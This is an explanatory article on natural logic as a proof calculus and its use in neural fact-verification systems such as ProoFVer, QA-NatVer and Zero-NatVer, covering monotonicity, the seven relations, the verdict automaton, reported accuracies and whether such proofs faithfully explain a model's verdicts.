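# Natural logic proofs as explanations of AI reasoning, and their limits with time, numbers and quantity

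## What is natural logic, and what does one of its proofs look like?

Natural logic is a way of proving inferences directly on ordinary sentences, without translating them into formulas. A proof turns one sentence into another through small edits, each of which replaces, inserts or deletes a phrase. Each edit has a label for the relation between the old phrase and the new one. The two phrases may mean the same thing, one may be more general than the other, or they may exclude each other. A fixed rule then combines the labels to give the relation between the first and last sentences.

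The basic method is old, but its recent use in artificial intelligence is largely in fact verification, the task of deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Most verification systems rely on neural networks that output a verdict without showing the reasoning. In *ProoFVer*, Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) instead had a language model write a natural logic proof, and used a small fixed table to compute the verdict from the labels in the proof. A reader can apply the table by hand and see which phrase determined the verdict. What the calculus can express limits which claims can have such a proof and how much the proof explains.

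### Replacing a word and keeping the truth

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Every animal was fed" entails "every dog was fed" because dogs are animals and the word "every" lets you replace the noun right after it with a more specific one. The inference also works if "was fed" is replaced with "slept" or "escaped".

The same replacement can fail with another quantifier (an expression of quantity such as "every", "some" or "no"). "Some animal was fed" does not entail "some dog was fed", since the animal may have been a cat. With "some", we can instead replace "dog" with "animal", because "some dog was fed" entails "some animal was fed".

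A position in a sentence is an upward context if putting a more general phrase there keeps the sentence true, and a downward context if putting a more specific phrase there does. Contexts in English are upward by default, and particular words create the exceptions. The noun after "every" is in a downward context and the predicate is in an upward one, so "every dog was fed chicken" entails "every dog was fed". Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, list the contexts that the common quantifiers create. "Some" is upward in both positions, "no" is downward in both, and "not every" is upward in the noun and downward in the predicate. "Most" is upward in the predicate but neither upward nor downward in the noun, since "most dogs were fed" entails neither "most animals were fed" nor "most poodles were fed". "Not" and "without" also create downward contexts, and the "if" part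 of a conditional is one.

These contexts can be nested, and two reversals cancel, as two minus signs do in multiplication. MacCartney and Manning's *An extended model of natural logic* gives the example "Nobody can enter without pants". "Without" reverses the direction and "nobody" reverses it again, so "pants" ends up in an upward context, where a more general word can replace it. Since pants are clothes, the sentence entails "Nobody can enter without clothes".

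Natural logic avoids formulas, but this arithmetic still requires parsing the sentence. Van Benthem (2007), in *A Brief History of Natural Logic*, gives the example "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the ordinary reading, no man is able to kill all the dragons. "Dragon" is then in an upward context, so it follows that no mortal man can slay every animal. On a strained second reading, each dragon is such that no man can slay it, and the context is downward.

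### The seven relations

Replacing a word with a more general or more specific one relies on containment, and containment alone can't account for some very simple inferences. For example, "Stimpy is a cat" implies that Stimpy is not a poodle. Neither "cat" nor "poodle" is more general than the other, so upward and downward replacements can't produce this inference. It is valid because cats and poodles exclude each other.

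MacCartney and Manning built exclusion into the calculus by starting from sets. A noun or predicate stands for the set of things it is true of, and a sentence stands for the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two such sets, x and y, divide a universe U of everything under discussion into four regions: what is in both, only in x, only in y, and in neither. Each region is either empty or not, which makes sixteen cases. MacCartney and Manning set aside the nine in which x or y is empty or fills U, because words that apply to nothing or to everything are rare in ordinary speech, and this leaves seven cases.

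| Relation of x to y | Set definition | Example (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| equivalence | x = y | couch, sofa |
| forward entailment | x ⊂ y (y is strictly larger) | crow, bird |
| reverse entailment | x ⊃ y (x is strictly larger) | European, French |
| negation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y = U | human, nonhuman |
| alternation | x ∩ y = ∅ and x ∪ y ≠ U | cat, dog |
| cover | x ∩ y ≠ ∅ and x ∪ y = U | animal, nonhuman |
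| independence | all other cases | hungry, hippo |

Two terms related by negation or alternation can't both apply to the same thing. Under negation one of them must apply, as with "human" and "nonhuman", while alternation allows for things that are neither, as with "cat" and "dog". Most pairs of opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", are alternations because there is something in between, like lukewarm water. The names of two different people are also alternations.

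Cover, the least familiar of the seven relations, holds between "animal" and "nonhuman". Everything is at least one of the two, because humans are animals and everything else is nonhuman. Some things, such as dogs, are both.

Forward and reverse entailment are easy to mix up in fact verification, because the papers describe the proofs in two ways. MacCartney and Manning edit the premise until it becomes the conclusion, while Krishna and colleagues describe a proof as starting with the claim and replacing its phrases with phrases from the evidence. The labels still run from evidence to claim, so x is always the evidence phrase and y the claim phrase. Krishna and colleagues paraphrase forward entailment as "Claim span follows from evidence span", and Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, likewise use it where the evidence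 phrase entails the claim phrase. For example, if the evidence mentions a crow and the claim mentions a bird, the relation is forward entailment. Swapping the two words gives reverse entailment, because the claim phrase no longer follows from the evidence phrase.

### From phrases to sentences

Projection is the rule that turns the relation between two phrases into the relation between the sentences containing them. In an upward context, the relation stays the same. In a downward context, according to *NaturalLI* (Angeli and Manning, 2014), forward entailment swaps with reverse entailment, alternation swaps with cover, and equivalence, negation and independence stay the same.

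In the opening example, the evidence is "every animal was fed" and the claim is "every dog was fed". The relation of "animal" to "dog" is reverse entailment. The noun after "every" is in a downward context, so projection turns reverse entailment into forward entailment, and the evidence entails the claim.

The exchange of alternation and cover follows from the definitions, though it looks odder. If nobody is both French and German, then everybody is either not French or not German. People from Spain are neither French nor German, so they belong to both groups. "Not French" and "not German" therefore overlap and together include everyone, which is the definition of cover.

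Angeli and Manning's table is a simplification, which they call optimistic. The table is right about how containment projects, but how exclusion projects depends on the particular quantifier. The predicates of "every" and "some" are both upward contexts, but only "every" preserves the alternation between "early" and "late". "Everyone was early" and "everyone was late" cannot both be true (as long as there is anyone at all), while "someone was early" and "someone was late" can both be true and are independent. MacCartney and Manning keep a separate table of these cases for "some", "no", "every" and "not every". A program that used only the simple rule would wrongly take "someone was early" to refute "someone was late".

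### Combining relations, and the verdict automaton

A proof usually has several steps, so it has to combine relations. For example, it may use the relation of x to y and the relation of y to z to find the relation of x to z.

When two relations are chained, their definitions sometimes determine the result. "Fish" and "human" stand in alternation, and "human" and "nonhuman" in negation. Every fish is outside the set of humans, and everything outside that set is nonhuman, so the relation of "fish" to "nonhuman" is forward entailment. In other cases the definitions leave the result open, because two sets that both lie outside a third can have almost any relation to each other. For example, "dog" stands in alternation with "cat", and "cat" stands in alternation with "horse", "poodle" and "dog". Both steps are alternation in each chain, but the relation of "dog" to "horse" is alternation, to "poodle"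 it is reverse entailment, and to "dog" it is equivalence.

Of the 49 possible pairs of relations, MacCartney and Manning found that 32 combine into a single relation and 17 leave a choice among several. Their program records every such choice as independence, the relation that carries the least information. This is safe but loses information. When they combined randomly drawn relations in a computer experiment, it took only five combinations on average before nothing was known about how the two ends of the chain were related. Real proofs are not random, but a long proof with some noise in it will also gradually lose this information.

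Fact verification only has to determine whether the evidence entails the claim, excludes it, or does neither. Angeli and Manning noticed that the full table for combining the seven relations can be reduced to one with three states. Equivalence and forward entailment between the evidence and the sentence reached so far count as supported, negation and alternation count as refuted, and reverse entailment, cover and independence count as not enough information. The reduction loses nothing that affects the verdict. For example, a further negation turns negation into equivalence and alternation into forward entailment. Both results count as supported, so the table doesn't need to record which of the two relations came before. The same holds for every other pair of relations that share a state.

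The result is the verdict automaton, a fixed table of states and transitions. It starts in the supported state because the evidence entails itself. It then takes in one relation per proof step. Angeli and Manning called the states valid, invalid and unknown, and Krishna and colleagues renamed them using terms from fact verification.

| Relation in the proof step | From supported | From refuted | From not enough information |
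|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | supported | refuted | not enough information |
| forward entailment | supported | not enough information | not enough information |
| reverse entailment | not enough information | refuted | not enough information |
| negation | refuted | supported | not enough information |
| alternation | refuted | not enough information | not enough information |
| cover | not enough information | supported | not enough information |
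| independence | not enough information | not enough information | not enough information |

Each of these entries follows from the set definitions, which is clearest in the middle column. Let E be the set of situations in which the evidence is true, A the set for the sentence reached so far, and B the set for the sentence after the next step. In the refuted state, E and A have no situations in common.

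Negation makes B the complement of A. All of E lies outside A, so it lies inside B, which means the evidence entails the new sentence. Negating a refuted claim therefore gives a supported one, which is how the calculus handles double negation.

Alternation means only that B, like the evidence E, cannot be true together with A. Suppose the evidence is "the pet is a poodle" and the current sentence, A, is "the pet is a cat". The next sentence, B, might be "the pet is a dog", which the evidence entails, or "the pet is a horse", which the evidence excludes. Because both are in alternation with A, refuted plus alternation gives "not enough information".

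With forward entailment, the new sentence B covers all of A and something more, and the extra part may or may not overlap E. From "the pet is a cat", the next sentence could be "the pet is an animal", which is true of the poodle, or "the pet is a feline", which is false of it. So refuted plus forward entailment also gives not enough information.

Under reverse entailment, B is part of A. Since E does not overlap A, it cannot overlap B, and the state stays at refuted. For example, a pet that is not a cat is not a Siamese cat. Under cover, A and B together make up the universe. Since E is outside A, it must be inside B, and the state returns to supported.

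The fact-checking systems mostly do without cover. Krishna and colleagues found that it rarely applies and assign independence instead, as do Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023) in *QA-NatVer*. This substitution changes only one cell of the table. Both relations lead to the same result from the supported state, but from the refuted state the system now withholds a verdict it could have given with cover.

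Once a proof reaches "not enough information", the last column, no later step can move it out of that state, however clear the step is. The outcome therefore depends on the sequence of edits as well as on the first and last sentences. A proof that changed "dog" to "poodle" and back to "dog" would get stuck after reverse entailment and end without a verdict, even though its last sentence is identical to its first. Mislabelling a single step as independence also leaves an otherwise sound proof without a verdict. Strong and colleagues designed the way their system chooses among competing labels partly to avoid this state.

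### A proof from start to verdict

A natural logic proof can compare the claim "*The Trial* is a short story by Franz Kafka" with the evidence "*The Trial* is a novel written by Kafka". This example follows the pattern of the one Krishna and colleagues use to introduce their system. Each proof step pairs a phrase from the claim with a phrase from the evidence and assigns a relation to the pair. The claim has three phrases, so the proof has three steps.

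| Claim phrase | Evidence phrase | Relation | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | supported |
| *The Trial* | *The Trial* | equivalence | supported |
| is a short story | is a novel | alternation | refuted |
| by Franz Kafka | written by Kafka | equivalence | refuted |

The first step compares a title with itself, which leaves the state unchanged. In the second step, the evidence phrase and the claim phrase exclude each other, because a work cannot be both a novel and a short story. The relation is alternation rather than negation, because a work could be neither, such as a poem. This moves the automaton from supported to refuted. The third step pairs two ways of naming the same author, and this equivalence leaves the state unchanged. The proof ends in the refuted state, so the verdict is that the evidence refutes the claim. Projection changed none of these relations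 because no word in the claim creates a downward context.

If the evidence phrase had been "is not a short story", the middle relation would have been negation, because a thing either is a short story or is not, and the verdict would have been the same. If it had been "is a work of fiction", the relation would have been reverse entailment, because fiction includes short stories and other works, and the proof would have ended in "not enough information".

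Two proofs that ProoFVer itself produced show the other verdicts. The first claim is that Southampton F.C. is a soccer team, and the evidence describes Southampton as a professional association football club. The names are equivalent, and the description in the evidence is more specific than the one in the claim, so the second relation is forward entailment. Equivalence followed by forward entailment leaves the automaton at "supported". The second claim is that Prague Castle feeds over 1.8 million visitors a year, but according to the evidence it attracts that many. Attracting visitors and feeding them are independent, and this one relation is enough to make the verdict "not enough information", even though the castle, the number and the visitors all match.

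None of these proofs needed projection, but the inference from the evidence "Stimpy is a cat" to the claim "Stimpy is not a poodle" does. MacCartney and Manning use it to show all the parts of the calculus in use.

| Sentence reached | Edit | Relation of the phrases | After projection | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimpy is a cat | (start) | | | supported |
| Stimpy is a dog | "cat" becomes "dog" | alternation | alternation | refuted |
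| Stimpy is not a dog | insert "not" | negation | negation | supported |
| Stimpy is not a poodle | "dog" becomes "poodle" | reverse entailment | forward entailment | supported |

The sentence in the second row is false of Stimpy, but the proof still works because the automaton's state keeps track of that. Inserting "not" then turns a sentence the evidence excludes into one it entails. The last row replaces a general word with a more specific one, "poodle", which on its own is a reverse entailment. Because "poodle" comes after "not", in a downward context, projection turns this into a forward entailment. Without projection, the automaton would have ended in "not enough information" on an inference that any speaker of English accepts.

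### Where the calculus came from

Logicians have studied reasoning by replacement since antiquity. Van Benthem finds an upward step among the Chinese logicians of the Mohist school, in the fifth century BC, who reasoned that anyone riding a white horse is riding a horse. Aristotle's syllogisms rest on the same kind of step, and the medieval scholastics had a general doctrine of when one may replace a term with a stronger or weaker one. Van Benthem rejects as historically false the later textbook account that nineteenth-century formal logic had made all this obsolete. In the 1980s he and others revived the idea as a research programme called natural logic, a name the linguist George Lakoff had used in 1970. They asked how much inference can run directly on the surface of sentences. The centre of the programme was the monotonicity calculus, which attaches upward and downward markings to a grammar.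 Van Benthem proposed it in 1986, and Víctor Sánchez Valencia worked it out in a 1991 dissertation.

Computational linguists turned to natural logic because translating sentences into first-order logic, the standard formal language of logicians, was working badly. A 2005 system that took this approach found a proof for fewer than 4% of the problems in one widely used test of textual entailment. MacCartney and Manning built a program called NatLog, which added exclusion to the monotonicity calculus. On the single-premise problems of FraCaS, a suite of inference problems sorted by linguistic phenomenon, NatLog reached 70% accuracy and missed only one problem in the section on quantifiers. On a test with longer and more natural texts, its accuracy was 59%, partly because many of those problems depended on paraphrase or on time, which the program could not handle. Icard then gave the relations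 a more rigorous mathematical basis. Icard and Moss set out the resulting semantics, showing which mathematical classes of expression project which relations, and presented a proof that the rules for upward and downward replacement are complete.

Angeli and Manning's NaturalLI used that semantics for another purpose. Their program took a statement such as "no carnivores eat animals" and searched backwards, edit by edit, through a database of 270 million known facts for one that would prove or disprove it, such as "the cat ate a mouse", which disproves it. The program tracked truth during the search with the three-state automaton because it was simpler than the full table of combinations. The relations in NaturalLI still came largely from dictionaries and similar resources, with a learned penalty for every doubtful step. ProoFVer kept the automaton but used a language model to choose the relations.

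## How do language models write such proofs?

The verdict automaton is easy to run by hand, but producing its input is hard. This requires splitting the claim into phrases, finding the matching evidence phrase for each, and choosing a relation for every pair. A language model can learn to do this from examples, but examples are scarce. FEVER, a widely used fact-verification dataset, has about 145,000 training claims that annotators wrote by altering facts from Wikipedia. Each claim has a verdict and usually evidence, but no proof.

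The first neural versions learned only from the correct verdicts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In *Exploring End-to-End Differentiable Natural Logic Modeling* (2020), Feng, Zheng and colleagues treated the relations as hidden variables. They added up the probabilities of all sequences of relations that lead to the correct verdict, and trained the network to increase this sum. But many sequences reach the correct verdict through wrong relations, and this training rewards those too.

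*Neuro-symbolic Natural Logic with Introspective Revision for Natural Language Inference* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model picks one sequence of relations at a time, and training rewards it if the sequence leads to the right verdict. With five relations to choose from, a sentence of six phrases has 15,625 possible sequences, so good ones are hard to find by chance. When a sequence fails, a revision step looks for a small change that repairs it, starting with changes suggested by WordNet, a database of relations between word meanings.

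### ProoFVer: copying phrases under constraints

Krishna and colleagues trained ProoFVer's language model on complete proofs. The system first retrieves five sentences of evidence from Wikipedia. The language model, a sequence model called BART, then takes in the claim and these sentences and writes the proof.

BART could in principle write anything, so the program limits which tokens (words or pieces of words) it may choose at each point. This technique is called constrained decoding. Each proof step has three stages:

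1. The model copies words from the claim, starting where the previous step stopped, and chooses where the phrase ends.
2. It starts at any word in the evidence, copies onwards from there, and chooses where that phrase ends.
3. It writes one symbol for the relation between the two phrases.

The model keeps adding steps until it has copied the last word of the claim, so the proof can't leave out any part of the claim. Neither phrase in a step can contain invented words. The model still chooses where to cut the claim, how to pair the phrases and which relations to assign. When Krishna and colleagues limited these choices by fixing the cuts in advance and offering only one candidate phrase from each evidence sentence, accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 80.23% to 77.42%.

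The evidence phrases in one proof can come from different sentences, which matters for the 9.8% of development claims that need more than one sentence of evidence. ProoFVer got 67.45% of these claims right, compared with 60.1% for a version that wrote a separate proof for each sentence and took a majority vote.

### Where the training proofs came from

Writing 145,000 proofs by hand would have taken too long, so Krishna and colleagues built them by rule. One program cut each claim into phrases and another matched its words to words in the evidence. A set of rules then assigned relations to the pairs they could handle:

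- Identical phrases get equivalence, and phrases that differ only by a negation word get negation.
- A claim phrase with no counterpart in the evidence gets reverse entailment, because the claim then contains more than the evidence supports.
- A paraphrase database supplies relations for the phrase pairs it lists, and WordNet does the same for single words.
- Wikidata, a database of facts about named things, supplies relations between names. Two names for the same thing are equivalent, and two things of the same kind, such as the films *Rashomon* and *Inception*, are in alternation.

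These rules don't assign a relation to every step. If one step is missing its relation, there are six candidate proofs, one for each relation the system uses. Krishna and colleagues ran the candidates through the verdict automaton and kept those whose verdict matched the claim's verdict in FEVER. For 93.59% of claims, this left two candidates.

The researchers chose between the candidates using the logs of FEVER's annotators, which record how each annotator altered the original fact, for example by negating it, making it more general or substituting something similar. If the claim is refuted and the annotator substituted something similar, the altered words should be assigned the alternation relation. For 2.55% of claims, the filters left no candidates, so the researchers assigned the relations by hand.

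When Krishna and colleagues picked arbitrarily among the remaining candidates instead of using the logs, ProoFVer's accuracy on the development set fell by about 22 points, to 58.29%. All the training proofs chosen this way ended in the correct verdict, so a correct verdict is not enough to make a proof useful for training. To reduce the need for logs, the researchers also trained a classifier to predict the alterations. ProoFVer reached 64.65% when the classifier was trained on 1,800 logged claims, and 78.61% when it was trained on 60,000.

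### How accurate and how stable ProoFVer was

ProoFVer showed that a system could write proofs without losing accuracy. On FEVER's test set it reached 79.25%, against 75.96% for the better of two neural classifiers that used the same retrieval method. With a stronger retrieval method it reached 79.47%, then the highest accuracy on the public leaderboard. Its best competitor, a classifier that used the same stronger method, scored 79.16%.

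ProoFVer's lead was much larger on Symmetric FEVER, a set of counterfactual claims built to expose systems that guess the verdict from the claim's wording and pay little attention to the evidence. ProoFVer scored 81.70% without further training, 13.21 points above the next best system in the comparison. After some training on similar examples, all the systems scored about 85%. That training lowered the two classifiers' scores on ordinary FEVER claims by more than nine points, and ProoFVer's by less than three.

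A model can also be this robust without writing proofs. Aly and colleagues later trained DeBERTa, an ordinary neural classifier, on general inference data and just 32 FEVER claims. It scored 83.1% on Symmetric FEVER, compared with 82.1% for the fully trained ProoFVer.

Krishna and colleagues also measured how often superfluous evidence changes a model's verdict. Retrieval often returns sentences that share words with the claim but are irrelevant to it, and these shouldn't change a verdict of supported or refuted. Such sentences changed ProoFVer's verdict in 6.21% of cases, or 5.73% with the stronger retrieval method, compared with 9.36% to 12.35% for the three classifiers.

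The proofs were less reliable than the verdicts. Aly and colleagues looked at steps where the claim phrase and the evidence phrase were identical, so the relation had to be equivalence. ProoFVer gave a wrong relation in about 16.3% of these steps, usually independence. Independence moves the automaton permanently to "not enough information", so a proof that wrongly assigns it can have the right verdict only if the evidence leaves the claim open. Aly and colleagues suspect that the model learned shortcuts to the verdict from the rule-built training proofs.

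### QA-NatVer: choosing relations by asking questions

QA-NatVer, the system Aly and colleagues built, needs only a few dozen proofs to learn from. They wrote 68 by hand and normally trained on 32 of them. This is enough because the model only has to answer yes-or-no questions in plain English, not learn the notation of natural logic, and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions of this kind.

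Each relation except independence has its own yes-or-no question. If the claim is that Anne Rice was born in New Jersey and the evidence gives New Orleans as her birthplace, the question for equivalence is whether "in New Jersey" is a paraphrase of "in New Orleans". The question for alternation is whether one excludes the other. If the model outputs yes for several questions, the system uses the relation with the highest probability. If every output is no, the relation is independence.

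The questions contain only the two phrases, so a bad split can make them unanswerable. In one example, the claim is that a woman "was incapable of writing", but the evidence is that she wrote four books. If the system splits the claim phrase into "was incapable" and "of writing", neither half has a clear relation to its match in the evidence, so the system assigns independence to both and the proof ends without a verdict. If the phrase stays whole, the relation is negation and the evidence refutes the claim.

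QA-NatVer therefore tries many cuts. It starts with small phrases and also considers every run of up to four neighbouring phrases as a single phrase. A claim with five initial phrases gives 14 different phrases and 15 possible proofs. The system scores each proof by adding two numbers:

- The average probability of the answers behind its relations, with independence counted as 0.5.
- The probability the model gives to the proof's verdict when it receives the whole claim and all the evidence and answers directly.

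The system selects the proof with the highest total score. The model's direct verdict counts towards that score and so helps select the proof, but the automaton still computes the final verdict from the relations. Accuracy on FEVER fell by 3.7 points when the direct verdict was left out of the score, and by 7.7 points when the variable cuts were removed.

With 32 training proofs, QA-NatVer reached 64.0% accuracy on FEVER's development set, while ProoFVer reached 36.2%, hardly better than guessing among three verdicts. Replacing QA-NatVer's model with the stronger Flan-T5 raised its accuracy to 70.3%, 8.2 points below ProoFVer trained on its full data. On Symmetric FEVER, the Flan-T5 version scored 85.8%, higher than the fully trained ProoFVer.

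The question format accounts for much of this. When Aly and colleagues instead showed ChatGPT some examples and had it pick a relation from the list, its accuracy was 52.1%, partly because it chose independence too often. Human annotators judged 87.8% of the relations in QA-NatVer's proofs correct, against 63.4% for ProoFVer, even though ProoFVer's verdicts were more accurate.

### Zero-NatVer: no training proofs at all

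Writing even a few dozen training proofs requires someone who knows natural logic, and a system trained on one kind of claim may do badly on another. Strong, Aly and Vlachos designed Zero-NatVer to work without any training proofs. It guides Llama 3 8B, a general-purpose model with eight billion parameters, with instructions alone. The example in their paper is the claim that *Oliver Twist* was published before *The Pickwick Papers*, but the evidence dates *Oliver Twist* to 1837 and *The Pickwick Papers* to 1836.

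The system first splits the claim into phrases. At each step, the model can only copy the claim's next token or start a new phrase, so it can't skip or change a word. Here, one of the phrases is "was published before".

It then aligns each phrase with the evidence. The constraint on copying is looser than in ProoFVer, because the relevant words may not be next to each other. For instance, "was published before" must be matched with both publication dates. As a result, 12.4% of the phrases were aligned with text containing at least one token that wasn't in the evidence. The program later deletes any text that isn't in the evidence.

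While aligning, the model also writes a short free-text explanation of each match. For "was published before", it wrote that the evidence refutes the phrase because *Oliver Twist* came out after *The Pickwick Papers*. A keyword search turns this explanation into an alignment signal of "supports", "refutes" or nothing. The program then discards the explanation, so it does not appear in the proof.

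The signal limits which relations the system considers next. After "supports", only equivalence and forward entailment remain. After "refutes", the candidates are negation, reverse entailment and alternation. Without a signal, all five remain candidates. The signal matters because the next stage deals only with the two phrases. For example, a reader who sees "was published before" next to two dates can't determine the relation without knowing which date belongs to which book.

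To pick the relation, Zero-NatVer uses ten differently worded yes-or-no questions for each candidate, all written by the model itself. The system averages the answers, giving more weight to wordings the model answers with more confidence, and keeps every relation that scores above 0.5. If several pass, it picks the first in a fixed order of priority that starts with equivalence and ends with alternation. If none passes, it assigns independence.

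Strong and colleagues tested the system on four English datasets. Three contain real claims about climate change (Climate-FEVER), science (SciFact) and public health (PubHealth). The fourth, Hover, contains artificial claims that need evidence from several places. The table compares the accuracy of Zero-NatVer, the same model giving a verdict directly, and Zero-NatVer without alignment signals.

| Dataset | Zero-NatVer | Llama 3 asked directly | Zero-NatVer without alignment signals |
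|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 51.12% | 58.58% | 43.66% |
| SciFact | 58.33% | 57.00% | 55.00% |
| PubHealth | 70.01% | 78.18% | 55.22% |
| Hover | 60.27% | 57.00% | 58.73% |
| Average | 59.93% | 62.69% | 53.15% |

The model scored 2.76 points lower on average when it wrote a proof than when it was asked directly. Proofs helped a little on SciFact and Hover but hurt considerably on the other two datasets. Strong and colleagues point out that Llama 3's training data may have included some of these datasets, which would inflate the scores of its direct answers. That is possible, but memorized verdicts could also influence the free-text explanations and affect Zero-NatVer through the alignment signals.

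Among systems that write proofs, Zero-NatVer did best on average. It was 8.96 points ahead of QA-NatVer when both used Llama 3 without training proofs. It also beat the versions trained on FEVER, which did not transfer well. ProoFVer with its full training data averaged 52.9% on these four datasets, and QA-NatVer with 64 training proofs averaged 57.3%.

Removing the alignment signals lowered accuracy by 6.78 points on average and by almost 15 on PubHealth, more than removing any other component the researchers tested. Using one question per relation instead of ten lowered it by 2.79 points, removing the constraints on copying by 2.82, and weighting all the questions equally by 0.45. Much of the system's accuracy therefore depends on a judgement the model makes in free text, with the whole claim and all the evidence available to it. In the example of the two novels, the model compares the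 dates entirely in that text.

These accuracy figures reflect the models used at the time. BART dates from 2019, and Llama 3 8B is very small compared with the leading models of late 2026. The choice of model also makes a large difference. On SciFact, Zero-NatVer scored 41.67% with the smallest version of Llama 2 and 60.33% with the largest.

### What happens to projection

ProoFVer, QA-NatVer and Zero-NatVer skip projection and pass the model's relations straight to the automaton. The model therefore has to account for context, such as a "not" earlier in the sentence, when it chooses each relation.

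| System | Training proofs | How it chooses a relation | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | none, only verdicts | GPT-2, trained by reward | computed with a parser |
| ProoFVer | about 145,000, built by rule | BART writes it as part of the proof | left to the model |
| QA-NatVer | 32, written by hand | yes-or-no questions | left to the model |
| Zero-NatVer | none | alignment signal, then yes-or-no questions | left to the model |

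A proof can reach the wrong verdict. The evidence "Stimpy is a cat" entails the claim "Stimpy is not a poodle", but suppose a system splits the claim into "Stimpy", "is not" and "a poodle". The names are equivalent, "is" and "is not" are related by negation, and "a cat" and "a poodle" by alternation. The negation moves the automaton from "supported" to "refuted", and the alternation then moves it to "not enough information".

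Projection would fix this. Because "a poodle" comes after "not", projection turns alternation into cover, which moves the automaton from refuted back to supported. But the three fact-checking systems don't use cover, so adding projection alone would not be enough.

A model can still reach the right verdict if it splits the claim into different phrases. If it treats "is not a poodle" as one phrase, it only has to recognise that this follows from "is a cat", which is forward entailment. The reasoning about "not" then happens inside the model, and the proof shows only its result.

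How likely the model is to get this right depends on the system. BART has the whole claim and all the evidence as input when it writes a relation, so it can in principle learn to account for a distant "not". QA-NatVer's questions contain only the two phrases, so a negation outside them has no effect. Zero-NatVer's questions have the same limitation, but its alignment signals come from a stage that has the full context. Mistakes of this kind probably do little harm on FEVER, because its claims average fewer than ten words and seldom combine several quantifiers and negations.

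Feng and colleagues did compute projection, using a parser that marks how each word's context changes a relation. On MoNLI, a dataset in which half the examples involve downward contexts, their system reached 87.8%, against 53.0% for BERT and 57.5% for GPT-2, two ordinary language models trained on the same data. Other components of the system could explain part of this lead. But in a separate test, giving BERT and GPT-2 the parser's markings as extra input did not help them, which suggests that applying the rule explicitly matters.

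Computing projection also introduces errors. On SNLI, a general inference dataset where downward contexts are rare, the system scored 87.5%, compared with 89.5% for GPT-2. Feng and colleagues traced a significant share of the system's failures to parsing errors.

### Successors

Zero-NatVer seems to have no direct successor yet. In *SoK*, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) surveyed formal methods in fact-checking up to the end of August 2026. For natural logic, they list ProoFVer, QA-NatVer, Zero-NatVer and *TabVer* (2024), which adds arithmetic for evidence in tables. They found works by following citations rather than searching exhaustively, so they may have missed some. Another survey, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also lists no natural logic system later than TabVer.

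*Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026) describes a related system that doesn't use natural logic. (This is Xuyao Feng, not the Yufei Feng of the earlier systems.) The system translates each sentence into a logical formula made of small units, such as "dog runs". A neural network predicts which units of one sentence entail or contradict units of the other, and a logic solver computes the verdict from these links.

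Like the natural logic system of 2020, their network learns the links from verdicts alone. Several sets of links can lead to the same verdict, so in both systems a correct verdict does not guarantee correct links. Their system is also less accurate than a network of the same kind that classifies the sentences directly. It scored 78.22% on SNLI, against 85.23% for the direct classifier, and 61.40% against 79.11% on MNLI, a dataset with more varied kinds of text. In a sample of 2,000 errors, the translation into formulas had lost or distorted some of the meaning in 66.2% of cases, and the network had chosen an unacceptable link in 63.2%.

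## In what sense does the proof explain the verdict?

The verdict automaton takes only relations as input, so a natural logic proof contains everything the last stage of the system used to reach its verdict. Krishna and colleagues argue that this makes the proofs faithful explanations, and call ProoFVer "faithful by construction". Feng and colleagues also describe their system's explanations as faithful, and Kekatos and colleagues repeat the claim about ProoFVer in their survey. The claim holds for the step from relations to verdict, but it does not cover how the network chose the phrases and relations.

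### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation shows what the system computed its decision from. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

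This can easily happen when one component makes the decision and another, trained on explanations written by people, writes a text to go with it. The text may be convincing because the second component learned to write convincing texts. Krishna and colleagues similarly point out that fact-checking systems that highlight or summarise evidence can't guarantee that the highlighted words influenced the verdict.

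Jacovi and Goldberg also say that asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot establish its faithfulness, since anyone able to judge faithfulness would already understand the model. They warn against trusting a system merely because its explanations are built in. Attention weights, the numbers that control how strongly a network draws on each word of its input, were once treated as built-in explanations, but later experiments cast doubt on them. Natural logic proofs are also built in, so they need the same scrutiny.

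Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation of a neural network to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so leaves something out. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which models and inputs. For a natural logic proof, the answer differs between the two stages of the system.

### From relations to verdict

In the proof about *The Trial*, the relations are equivalence, alternation and equivalence, and the verdict is that the evidence refutes the claim. If the middle relation changes and the other two stay the same, the automaton gives these verdicts:

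| Relation in the middle step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| equivalence or forward entailment | supported |
| negation or alternation | refuted |
| reverse entailment or independence | not enough information |

A reader can see which steps mattered by changing a relation in the proof and working out the new verdict, without running the network. In the proof about Prague Castle, the relation between "feeds" and "attracting" is independence and the other three relations are equivalence. Changing the independence to equivalence makes the verdict "supported", but changing any one of the three equivalences leaves it at "not enough information" because the independence is still there.

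Other kinds of explanation need experiments to establish this. To test a highlighted word, for example, researchers delete it from the input and check whether the prediction changes. If an explanation can produce decisions, they can measure how often these match the model's, a measure Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity. The decision produced by a natural logic proof always matches the system's, because the system decides by running the automaton on the proof.

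A proof is guaranteed to be faithful even when one of its relations is wrong. ProoFVer sometimes wrongly assigns independence to two identical phrases, but the proof is still faithful because this mistake is what sent the automaton to "not enough information". A developer can find the faulty step and see its effect.

The automaton, however, takes only the relations as input, not the phrases. If someone replaced every phrase in a finished proof with a nonsense word and kept the relations, the verdict would be the same. The phrases affect the verdict only if the network used them to choose the relations, and nothing in the construction ensures that it did. Readers will naturally assume so, because the proof shows "is a novel", "is a short story" and "alternation" side by side.

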